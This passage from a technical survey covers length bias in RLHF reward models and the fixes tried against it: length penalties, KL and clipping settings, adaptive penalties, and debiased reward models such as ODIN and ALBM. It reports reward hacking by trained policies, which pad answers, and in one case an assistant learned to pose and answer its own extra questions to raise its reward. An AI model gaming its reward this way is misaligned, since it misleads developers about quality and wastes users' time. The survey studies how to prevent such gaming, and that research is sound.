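| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Leaving out long answers | 127 tokens, 48% | did not converge | did not converge |
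| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |

The length penalty failed on two of the three datasets, where the reward did not rise during training. Variants that penalised only answers above a threshold failed in similar ways, and stricter versions generally did worse. On RLCD, the penalty removed 22 of the 35 tokens that PPO had added. The policy's win rate was 44%, compared with 37% for the fine-tuned model and 50% for standard PPO, so it kept about half of PPO's improvement. Some of the loss may be due to the simulated annotators marking answers down for being shorter.

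Singhal and colleagues see the failures as further evidence that PPO relies on length. That fits WebGPT, where only 2% of the reward gain was unrelated to length, so a policy under a length penalty has few other ways to increase its reward. It fits Stack less well, because the penalty failed there too even though more than half of the gain was unrelated to length.

None of the other three changes worked well everywhere. Reward scaling gave the best result on WebGPT, where it cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in win rate, but on RLCD its win rate fell by nine points. Reward scaling can also act as a change in the KL penalty, because in the formula for the optimal policy, subtracting a mean from the reward has no effect and dividing the reward by $\sigma$ is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. The WebGPT runs are consistent with this, since reward scaling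 and the stronger KL penalty ended with similar lengths (128 and 120 tokens) and nearly identical average rewards (−0.05 and −0.06).

None of these changes stopped answers from growing, and every run that converged had a lower reward than standard PPO. The share of the reward gain that came from length stayed about the same.

### ODIN's search for better settings

*ODIN* searched much more widely. It trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens, on human preference data from the OpenAssistant project, and GPT-4 judged the results on 300 prompts. The PPO grid had 324 combinations, from three learning rates, four KL strengths, three clipping ranges, three limits on the reward and three batch sizes, though some runs with the weakest KL penalty remained unfinished. Each run took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

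A stronger KL penalty prevented large increases in length, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its win score. A narrower PPO clipping range, which allows smaller changes at each step, raised the Pareto front by about 2.5 points. The batch size controls how many answers come from a slightly older version of the policy. More of these older samples led to longer answers and lower win scores near the starting length. The hypothesis in *ODIN* had been that they would reduce reward hacking, because an older policy has had less time to learn it.

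Reward clipping, which differs from PPO's clipping, replaces any reward above a limit $c$ with $c$, and any reward below $-c$ with $-c$. This limits what a policy can gain from extreme scores. In the earlier example, a limit of 1.0 gives both answers a reward of 1.0, so the long answer loses its advantage, whether or not it was deserved. A well-chosen limit improved PPO's win score near the starting length. When *ODIN* repeated the test with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value network, a limit of 1 was strict enough to hinder learning.

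These findings don't provide a tuning rule, because the settings affected one another. With reward clipping on, the strength of the KL penalty hardly mattered near the starting length. The narrowest PPO clipping range was also no longer clearly best, as ranges of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. A developer therefore can't tune the settings one at a time. The best results came from tuning them all together, and the experiment gives no evidence that the same combination would suit another model or dataset.

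The length penalty raised the Pareto front for both algorithms, though by less than the modified reward model that *ODIN* proposed. This is a better result than Singhal and colleagues found, perhaps because *ODIN* tried several values of $\alpha$, including very small ones. But the comparison favours the penalty, because *ODIN* matched the other settings and then ran the penalised version with several values of $\alpha$. That gave the penalised version more points on the plot, and more points tend to raise a Pareto front by chance alone.

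### Why a fixed charge goes out of date

Even a well-tuned $\alpha$ may stop being right as the policy changes. Suppose the aim is for the penalised reward to have no correlation with length. That requires

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r - \alpha L,\, L) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)} = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_L},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_L$ are their standard deviations. For the two answers in the earlier example, this again gives 0.005. All three quantities on the right depend on which answers the policy writes, and training changes those answers.

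For example, if reward and length have a correlation of 0.7 and standard deviations of 1 point and 50 tokens, the right penalty is 0.014 points per token. If the standard deviation of length later rises to 100 tokens and the other two figures stay the same, the right penalty falls to 0.007. If $\alpha$ is still 0.014, the penalised reward has a correlation of −0.7 with length, so it favours short answers as strongly as the original reward favoured long ones.

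*ODIN* raises this objection against Singhal and colleagues' formula, which varies with the standard deviation of the reward but not with the reward's covariance with length. However, *ODIN*'s own solution was a constant $\alpha$, which varies with neither. Lamparth and colleagues make the more general point that how far a reward depends on length is determined by both the reward and the set of answers it scores, so a correction measured on preference data may be wrong for the answers that a trained policy writes.

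Some newer methods adjust the charge during training. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a target $B$ for the average number of tokens and maximises reward subject to that limit. The penalised reward is $r - \lambda\,(L - B)/B$, and the strength $\lambda$ changes after each step in proportion to how far the average length $\bar L$ is from the target:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B} - 1\right)\right)$$

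Here $\eta$ is a step size. If the target is 200 tokens and answers average 260, $\lambda$ rises by $0.3\eta$. Once the average drops below 200, $\lambda$ falls. *Leash* (2025) uses a similar rule and keeps $\lambda$ between a lower and an upper bound.

This removes the need to guess $\alpha$, but the developer has to choose $B$ instead. Because the target applies to the average, a policy can still write more for hard prompts than for easy ones, which is the aim of *LACONIC*. But the policy will use its tokens wherever they earn the most reward, and with a biased reward model that may be where the bias is largest. *SIRI* (2025) rejected adaptive penalties because different length limits may need different penalty strengths and training was less efficient. Instead, it gives no reward unless a correct answer appears within a set number of tokens.

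### Penalties that start at a threshold

*LACONIC*, *Leash* and *SIRI* concern reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models' reward usually comes from a rule that checks the final answer, so there is no reward model with a length bias to correct. The length penalty is meant to save computation and deal with answers that reach the maximum length. The results therefore show how penalties behave in training, but not how well they remove length bias.

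*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, charges nothing until an answer approaches the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & L \le L_{\max} - L_c \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_c) - L}{L_c}, & L_{\max} - L_c < L \le L_{\max} \\[6pt] -1, & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

*DAPO*'s settings apply no penalty to the first 16,384 tokens, then increase it steadily to a full point at 20,480. Because a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, a correct answer with the full penalty gets 0, which is still better than a short wrong answer. If wrong answers earned 0 instead, the two would score the same. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore halved the penalty when it adapted the recipe to rewards of 0 and 1.

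Adding this penalty raised *DAPO*'s score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 38% to 41%. The recipe already included two other improvements, so the gain might have been larger or smaller without them. *ReSPO* (September 2026) still uses this form, starting the penalty at 4,096 tokens and reaching a full point at 8,192. A larger penalty is not necessarily better. When *DARTS* (2026) tried one in place of its own method for avoiding very long answers, performance fell by 2–7% across its tests.

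A fixed limit also reduces accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a version that cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, the limit made answers a quarter as long and accuracy hardly changed (87.2% without the limit, 86.5% with it). On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 32.5%. The extra tokens were needed on AIME but mostly not on MATH500, which is the two-prompt problem described earlier.

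### Penalties that compare answers to the same prompt

One way round this is to judge each answer's length against other answers to the same prompt. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, samples a group of answers and computes

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}},$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer receives $\lambda_i$, and a wrong one receives $\lambda_i$ only if it is negative. The result, multiplied by a weight, is added to the ordinary reward. With lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, correct answers receive +0.5, 0 and −0.5, while wrong answers receive 0, 0 and −0.5. A policy therefore can't earn a bonus by giving up quickly. The penalty slowed early training, so the Kimi team first trained without it and switched it on later.

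The formula adapts to hard prompts, where all the answers are long, but it can overreact on easy ones. If the shortest answer has 1,000 tokens and the longest 1,010, those ten tokens make the same difference as 2,000 tokens did in the example above. A related penalty by Arora and Zanette, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes, has a similar weakness. It charges only correct answers, and measures their length in standard deviations from the group's average:

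$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}\right)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Answers to an easy prompt have similar lengths, so the standard deviation of those lengths is small and a few extra tokens can increase the penalty a lot. Li and colleagues tested this penalty at two strengths. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at about 41%, but on MATH500 it fell from 87.2% to 76.0% with the weaker penalty and 60.5% with the stronger one, because the policy had learned to skip necessary steps on easy problems.

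GRPO measures each reward against its group, which adds a complication. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and the penalty is $\alpha$ per token. The advantage of answer $i$ is then

$$\hat A_i = \frac{(1 - \alpha L_i) - (1 - \alpha \bar L)}{\alpha\,\sigma_L} = -\frac{L_i - \bar L}{\sigma_L},$$

and $\alpha$ has cancelled out. A tiny penalty pushes the policy towards shorter answers to this prompt exactly as hard as a large one. *DAPO* avoids the problem by skipping prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

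A correct answer can also get a negative advantage in a mixed group. If three correct answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 after the penalty and one wrong answer has 0, the average is 0.55, so training makes the third correct answer less likely. *SmartThinker* (2026) prevents this by recalculating the penalty's strength for each group. In this example, it would have to reduce the penalty by at least three eighths. The penalty has to be weaker when more answers are correct, and zero when all of them are.

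### Recent results with reward models

Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about additive penalties. At every penalty strength they tried, the policy quickly shortened its answers and the task reward suffered. They argue that a policy can always raise an additive reward by writing less, even if it hasn't found a way to write better. A run with the Kimi penalty collapsed, although Moonshot had trained a strong model with it. This may be partly because the Kimi team delayed switching the penalty on. Li and colleagues were also testing these penalties as rivals to their own method, which multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length.

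In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe building a Russian-language assistant for the company T-Tech. Without a penalty, their policy learned to add extra questions to its responses and answer them. The simpler additive penalties they tried did not stop this reward hacking, so they too chose a penalty that multiplies the reward.

That penalty shortened answers more when combined with a stronger KL penalty. When Tsymboi and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, average length on a public benchmark fell from 1,274 tokens to 1,220, and the score rose from 82.7 to 86.0. On the company's own benchmark, length fell from 362 tokens to 320, but the score slipped from 59.1 to 58.3. At 1,220 tokens, the answers on the public benchmark were shorter than the fine-tuned model's, which averaged 1,388.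 None of Singhal and colleagues' changes to PPO had made answers shorter than the fine-tuned model's.

The KL penalty may also explain why, without a length penalty, answers grew much more in some recent reports than in others. Lamparth and colleagues saw growth of 6% with $\beta = 0.02$. Li and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model with $\beta = 0.001$, and the average answer from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model doubled, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The two projects also used different base models and prompts, and Li and colleagues transformed the reward before training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of $\beta$.

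## Can a reward model be trained not to reward length?

Developers can train a reward model whose scores barely correlate with length, and policies trained against it usually write shorter answers. However, the corrected model often matches people's choices less well than an uncorrected one, and it may still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Unlike a length penalty, a reward model processes the whole answer, so in principle it could learn to reward a needed warning but not repetition. It is doubtful whether preference pairs alone can teach it the difference, because better answers are often longer too.

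### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the data that their reward models learned from:

- Length balancing discards pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. They grouped the pairs by length difference in steps of ten tokens. If the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, balancing removes 100 of the 300.
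- Random pairing adds pairs with an off-topic answer. It takes the answer that lost on one prompt and marks it as better than an answer that won on a different prompt. These pairs enlarged the data by 25%.
- Confidence-based truncation uses the margins described earlier. They trained a new model on about half of the pairs, those with low margins, in case a few easy pairs were teaching the length rule.

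The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences, followed by the correlation between score and length across eight answers to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

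Balancing should reduce accuracy somewhat, because people still choose the longer answer more often in the test pairs and the model can no longer use this. On WebGPT, the balanced model did worse than always picking the longer answer, which is right 55.7% of the time, so it had learned almost nothing besides length that predicts preferences. On Stack, the balanced model still predicted 61.9% of preferences correctly, and its scores had almost no correlation with length, so it had learned to use other features of the answers.

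On RLCD, balancing barely weakened the correlation. Balancing makes length useless as a predictor across the whole dataset, but the model can still learn features that tend to come with length. Suppose that in half of the pairs one reply is clearly more helpful and also longer, while in the other half the shorter reply is preferred for reasons the model can't detect. The data are balanced, but the model learns only from the first half, where good replies are long. This fits Singhal and colleagues' view that a few easy pairs dominate training. Removing easy pairs didn't help, however. On RLCD, the margins then bunched around zero, much as they had on WebGPT, the dataset with the strongest length bias.

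They then trained policies with PPO against the new reward models. This table gives average length and win rate against standard PPO.

| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (fine-tuned model) | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Original | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Balanced | no result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
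| Truncated | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |
| Random pairs added | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |

The balanced Stack model gave the most encouraging result. Its policy wrote shorter answers than the fine-tuned model, and the simulated annotators still preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. Random pairing did equally well on Stack without shortening the answers, so a better reward model does not have to lead to shorter answers.

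On RLCD, random pairing cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy wrote longer answers than it did with the original reward model. The correlation is a poor predictor of how long a policy's answers will become, because it doesn't measure the size of the length bonus and is calculated from answers written before reinforcement learning.

Balancing can also overcorrect, making answers shorter than they were before PPO. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the balancing on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%, and answers averaged 125 tokens after PPO, compared with 198 before PPO and 261 after PPO with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy's answer on 25% of prompts and the ordinary policy's on 45%.

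Balancing is still used, sometimes with other corrections. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines it with a length term in the reward model's loss. The paper treats the total reward as a quality score plus $\rho \cdot \mathrm{len}(y)$, so that the score the network learns can reflect quality rather than length. This assumes that the length bonus grows linearly with length.

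### A second model that absorbs length

Shen and colleagues instead let a second network learn the bias. They trained two reward models together, a main expert with 7 billion parameters and a bias expert with 560 million, and combined them as a product of experts. In the standard version of this technique, one multiplies the two experts' probabilities and rescales them. If the main expert scores the preferred answer $m$ points higher than the rejected one, and the bias expert scores it $b$ points higher, the combined probability is

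$$\frac{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(b) + \sigma(-m)\,\sigma(-b)} = \sigma(m+b).$$

Multiplying the probabilities is therefore the same as adding the margins. During training, a pair's effect on the main expert is proportional to the remaining error, $1-\sigma(m+b)$. If the main expert scores both answers equally and the bias expert scores the longer one two points higher, the error is only 0.12 when people chose the longer answer, because the bias expert already predicts that choice. The error is 0.88 when they chose the shorter one, so that pair has about seven times as much effect on the main expert.

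This loss has no term for length, so Shen and colleagues had to steer the bias expert towards learning it. They made the expert small and gave it a higher learning rate, since such models tend to pick up simple patterns. They also added random noise to its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The noise obscures what the words mean but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. They discarded the bias expert before PPO and used only the main expert's reward.

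On Anthropic's dialogue data, PPO with an ordinary reward model made a fine-tuned Alpaca model's answers 34% longer, compared with 14% when the main expert was used as the reward model. Human annotators, who judged only a limited number of answers, gave the policy trained with the main expert a 57% win rate against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half a win. GPT-4 gave it 60%.

The separation was incomplete, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one built on LLaMA. The bias expert may also have learned more than length. In tests with models of different sizes, its accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main expert's. At 7.1 billion parameters, the bias expert scored 66.7% and the main expert 67.5%. Unless length alone predicts that many preferences,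 the bias expert had learned something about content, which weakened the training signal for the main expert to learn the same thing.

### ODIN's two scores

*ODIN* avoids this problem by defining length explicitly. A single network reads the answer, and two final layers, called heads, turn its internal representation into a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The ranking loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to their sum:

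$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss alone doesn't determine which head should account for length, because only the sum matters. A correlation loss settles that:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with the token count $L$ over a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it.

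The orthogonality loss, $|W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the two heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards right angles, so that the heads use different directions in the network's representation. It can't replace the correlation loss, because the covariance between the two scores is $W_Q \Sigma W_L^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is the representation's covariance matrix, and this can be large even when $W_Q W_L^{\top}$ is zero.

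Both extra losses have an unwanted solution in which all the weights in $W_Q$ are zero. Every answer then gets the same quality score, so the score doesn't correlate with length, and $W_Q$ doesn't overlap with the length head. *ODIN* prevents this by rescaling the weights of both heads with weight normalisation. The full loss is the sum of the three parts, with the correlation loss counted once for each answer in the pair. After training, reinforcement learning uses only $r^Q$, so the length head is no longer needed.

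On held-out preference data, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03. Its rank correlation with length, Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. The next table splits accuracy by which answer people preferred.

| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
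| Two heads, correlation loss only | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, both extra losses | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures would be unlikely if the score ignored length. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Given the accuracies in the table, the ordinary reward model must have picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the full two-headed model in about 73%. The correction therefore removed less than half of the excess over the human figure. Some of the remaining excess may be legitimate, because random errors in the labels pull the human figure towards 50%.

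Another possible explanation is that *ODIN* measures correlation across batches that mix answers to different prompts, while reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 tokens to one prompt score 0.5 and 1.5, and answers of 300 and 400 tokens to another score 0 and 1. The correlation across all four is zero, yet the longer answer scores one point higher for each prompt. Training can produce this result without increasing the ranking loss, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes no predicted preference. Measuring the correlation separately for each prompt would show whether this happened.

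With both PPO and ReMax, policies trained on the quality score had a higher Pareto front than those trained on the ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary runs had the benefit of reward clipping, length penalties and a larger search for good settings. *ODIN* suggests that this is partly because a penalty proportional to length can remove only a linear relationship between reward and length, whereas the trained quality score also lost its rank correlation with length.

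Eight college students compared these policies with policies trained on the ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They judged 60 prompts at each of three average lengths, about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, with the policies matched for length. The students preferred the two-headed model's policy at all three lengths, by a wider margin as length increased. Because the lengths were matched, this is good evidence that the gain didn't come only from brevity. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 32.7% to 34.6%, compared with 33.9% for an ordinary policy of similar length. Scores on three other benchmarks barely changed.

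One example shows the kind of text that the method removed. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, both policies replied that the sum is 8. The two-headed model's policy used 18 tokens, while the penalised policy used 69 because it repeated the correction and offered further help.

Bu and colleagues reproduced the shortening but found a larger loss of accuracy. In their WebGPT test, ODIN's accuracy was 57.9%, more than four points below the ordinary reward model's. The policy trained with ODIN produced answers averaging 206 tokens, about a fifth shorter than the ordinary policy's 261. It won 28% of comparisons between the two and lost 31%, which is close to parity, though Bu and colleagues were testing ODIN as a rival to their own method.

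### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

Bu and colleagues argue that earlier corrections lose accuracy because people do want long answers to some questions. Their example is a request for a simple explanation of a topic, where they expect readers to welcome detail, as against a question about what gives garlic its spice, where a direct answer will do. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

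$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

The weight $w(x)$ sets how much the length score counts for that prompt. Training uses the correlation and orthogonality losses as before, and also requires the quality and length heads to predict preferences separately. Unlike ODIN, ALBM keeps the length head during reinforcement learning. These additions make scoring an answer 0.75% slower.

The table below shows the results on WebGPT. The last two columns give the share of pairs that each reward model got wrong, split by which answer people preferred.

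| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, longer preferred | Errors, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

If we assume that people preferred the longer answer in about 56% of these test pairs, as Singhal and colleagues found for WebGPT as a whole, the ordinary reward model picked the longer one about 73% of the time. Balancing and ODIN lowered this to about 48%, and ALBM lowered it to about 59%, the closest to the human rate. ALBM also shows that a reward model can have a near-zero correlation between reward and length and still favour the longer answer within pairs.

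After PPO, ALBM's policy wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 198 for the fine-tuned model and 261 for the ordinary policy. GPT-4o preferred ALBM's policy to the ordinary policy on 37% of prompts, preferred the ordinary policy on 28%, and rated the rest as ties.

These results don't show that the third head had learned which prompts call for detail. Bu and colleagues call their two groups of test pairs "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral", but they sorted the pairs by whether the preferred answer was longer, without looking at the prompt. A model that applied the same moderate length bonus to every prompt could also have had balanced error rates.

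A separate test measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed when the preferred answer was lengthened and the rejected one shortened, and vice versa. In four Reddit communities, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, ALBM's dependence on length roughly followed the correlation between length and human ratings. ODIN's was low, and the ordinary model's was high throughout. This is the right kind of evidence, though four communities are few.

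The accuracy gain is less general. ALBM beat the ordinary reward model on WebGPT and on a set of Anthropic dialogues. It was slightly less accurate on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%) and when built on Llama 3 8B (63.3% against 64.5%) or Vicuna-13B (62.9% against 63.3%). In all five tests, it was more accurate than both balancing and ODIN.

### Rewriting answers to change one thing at a time

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) try to remove the influence of length altogether, rather than decide where length is appropriate. They add pairs that ordinary preference data rarely contain, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers. It either changed the length while keeping the meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition, or made the content worse while keeping the length, for example by removing details or changing facts.

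Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If it switches to B when A is shortened to B's length without changing its meaning, the original choice depended on length. Kim and colleagues treated a pair as biased when more than half of such rewrites reversed the choice, which happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. For these pairs, they trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to an equally long version with worse content. Both answers in each new pair are about equally long, so length can't explain which one is better. This yielded about 412,000 training pairs.

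One weakness of the method is that a reward model, rather than people, labels the shortened A and B. If that model scores content badly, its mistakes end up in the new labels. A separate classifier checked that the rewrites kept their meaning, but a shorter version may still have lost a useful detail.

Kim and colleagues tested five reward models on the first version of RewardBench, including the uncorrected one and a version of ODIN. All five averaged between 48.6% and 50.6%, where guessing gets 50%. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen a much shorter answer, the uncorrected model was right only 25% of the time, and the fully retrained ones 49–51%. The correction had removed a systematic error but had not taught the models to recognise the better answer.

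Yet the policies improved. On AlpacaEval, with Llama 2 7B Chat as the opponent, PPO with the uncorrected reward model had a raw win rate of 28.5% and a length-controlled win rate of 19.0%. With the best corrected model, these rose to 32.6% and 37.2%, and answers were 45% shorter. The raw win rate matters most, because it rose despite the shorter answers and doesn't depend on AlpacaEval's length correction. Brevity alone can't explain the improvement, because the ODIN policy's answers were even shorter and its raw win rate was 11.3%. Kim and colleagues don't explain how a reward model that performs at chance on a benchmark can train a better policy. The benchmark may differ too much from the prompts used in training, or the pairs with worsened content may have trained the reward model to make distinctions that the benchmark doesn't measure.

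### Other recent methods

Research since 2025 has produced many more corrections, but none has become standard. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers. Its own method had the lowest correlation between score and length, at 0.468. Policies trained against that reward model kept their reasoning and knowledge scores. The correlation is still far above the near-zero figures that *ODIN* and Bu and colleagues report on their own test data, so it evidently depends on which answers are used to measure it.

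*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes each answer with a small number of hidden factors and tries to give less weight to those that reflect biases across the whole dataset, without specifying length as a bias in advance. But correctness also runs through the whole dataset, so a factor isn't necessarily a bias just because it appears throughout. *CoLD* (2025) applies counterfactual reasoning to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution.

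Other methods do not change the trained reward model's weights. Some, such as *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), estimate the effect of length and subtract it from the scores, as the next section describes. Others change the network's internal activity as it scores an answer. *SteerRM* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into separate features.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports better accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the preferred answer is shorter, without lowering overall accuracy. In the same tests, a length penalty and a length regression often improved accuracy on those pairs but lowered it on pairs where the preferred answer was longer.

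Such internal corrections don't always carry over to new data. Fein and colleagues tested a correction based on a probe, a simple model that locates length in the network's representation. On RewardBench 2, which differed from the data they had fitted it to, the correlation with length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in one reward model and did not change significantly in three others.

### Can preference pairs separate quality from length?

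Balancing, the product of experts and ODIN all assume that a reward consists of a quality part and a length part, and that preference data can show which is which. Suppose the reward that best explains people's choices is $r = q + bL$, where $q$ is true quality and $b$ is the annotators' unjustified bonus per token. For any number $c$,

$$q + bL = (q + cL) + (b - c)L,$$

so calling $q + cL$ the quality part fits every choice equally well. The labels can't decide between these splits, and the method has to bring in a rule of its own. ODIN's rule is that quality has no correlation with length.

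That rule is wrong if good answers really do tend to be longer. Suppose each extra 100 tokens makes an answer 0.3 points better on average. Removing the correlation takes away 0.3 points per 100 tokens from every answer. A 100-token warning worth 0.5 points then earns 0.2, which is still more than the −0.3 earned by 100 tokens of repetition. But a 100-token explanation worth 0.2 points now earns −0.1, so the policy will learn to leave it out.

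*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains when preference data can separate the effects of two features. All combinations of the features have to occur, a condition the paper calls latent positivity. One of its examples is completeness and conciseness, which rarely occur in the same answer. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects, and if they usually do, separating them is possible in principle but takes a lot of data.

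One experiment tested how correlation between features in the training data affects a reward model's accuracy. It used truthfulness and instruction-following, two ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset, and labelled the pairs with a known formula. When the features were uncorrelated in training, the reward model was right on 69.3% of test pairs similar to the training data and 64.5% of pairs where the two features favoured different answers. With a training correlation of 0.9, these figures fell to 67.6% and 57.8%, drops of 1.7 and 6.7 points. Length wasn't one of the features, but a policy that learns to pad its answers produces the same kind of change, because its answers get longer without getting better.

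In a second experiment, prompt type was correlated with the annotator's aim, which was either helpfulness or harmlessness. An architecture with a separate head for each aim improved the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of prompt type and aim. But when each prompt type always appeared with the same aim in training, every model scored just under 55% on unfamiliar combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend collecting data in which researchers vary the features deliberately. Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs follow the same principle, although a language model produced the variation.

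Deliberately varying the quality of answers may not separate quality from length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions about precision, completeness, nuance and similar qualities. Practising lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. These answers were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to reverse which was longer and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length.

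They decline to call this a bias, because a good legal answer may need more words to cover exceptions. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. A regenerated weak answer may also have gained useful content along with the extra words.

An outside measure of quality would help. In a clinical comparison, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) used a rubric to score answers on safety-critical qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score lower on these qualities. This is a good reason to stop a reward model trained on those preferences from rewarding length, at least as far as safety is concerned.

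But rubrics can miss quality too. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers score the legal answers against expert-written rubrics, the higher-quality answer won only 54.2% of the time. That is about 4 percentage points above chance, compared with 17 for direct comparisons. If two thirds of those 17 points come from length, about 6 remain, so much of the apparent advantage of direct comparison depends on whether the extra length was worth having.

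## Can the length bonus be estimated and subtracted from the reward?

The length bonus can be estimated and subtracted in seconds with an existing reward model. A developer scores a large batch of answers, works out the average score at each length, and subtracts that average from the score of each answer of that length. In published tests, this made most reward models more accurate, and policies trained on the corrected scores had higher length-controlled win rates. But the subtraction also removes credit for any real quality that tends to come with length. Some later methods try to avoid this by estimating the bonus among answers that are equally correct.

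### Fitting a curve of score against length

The method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* treats a reward model's score as the sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Here $r^*$ is the calibrated reward, $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer, and $b(|y|)$ is a bonus that depends only on length. Two equally long answers get the same bonus, so it cancels when their scores are subtracted. When the lengths differ, the gap between the scores includes $b(|y_1|) - b(|y_2|)$, which is the amount to remove.

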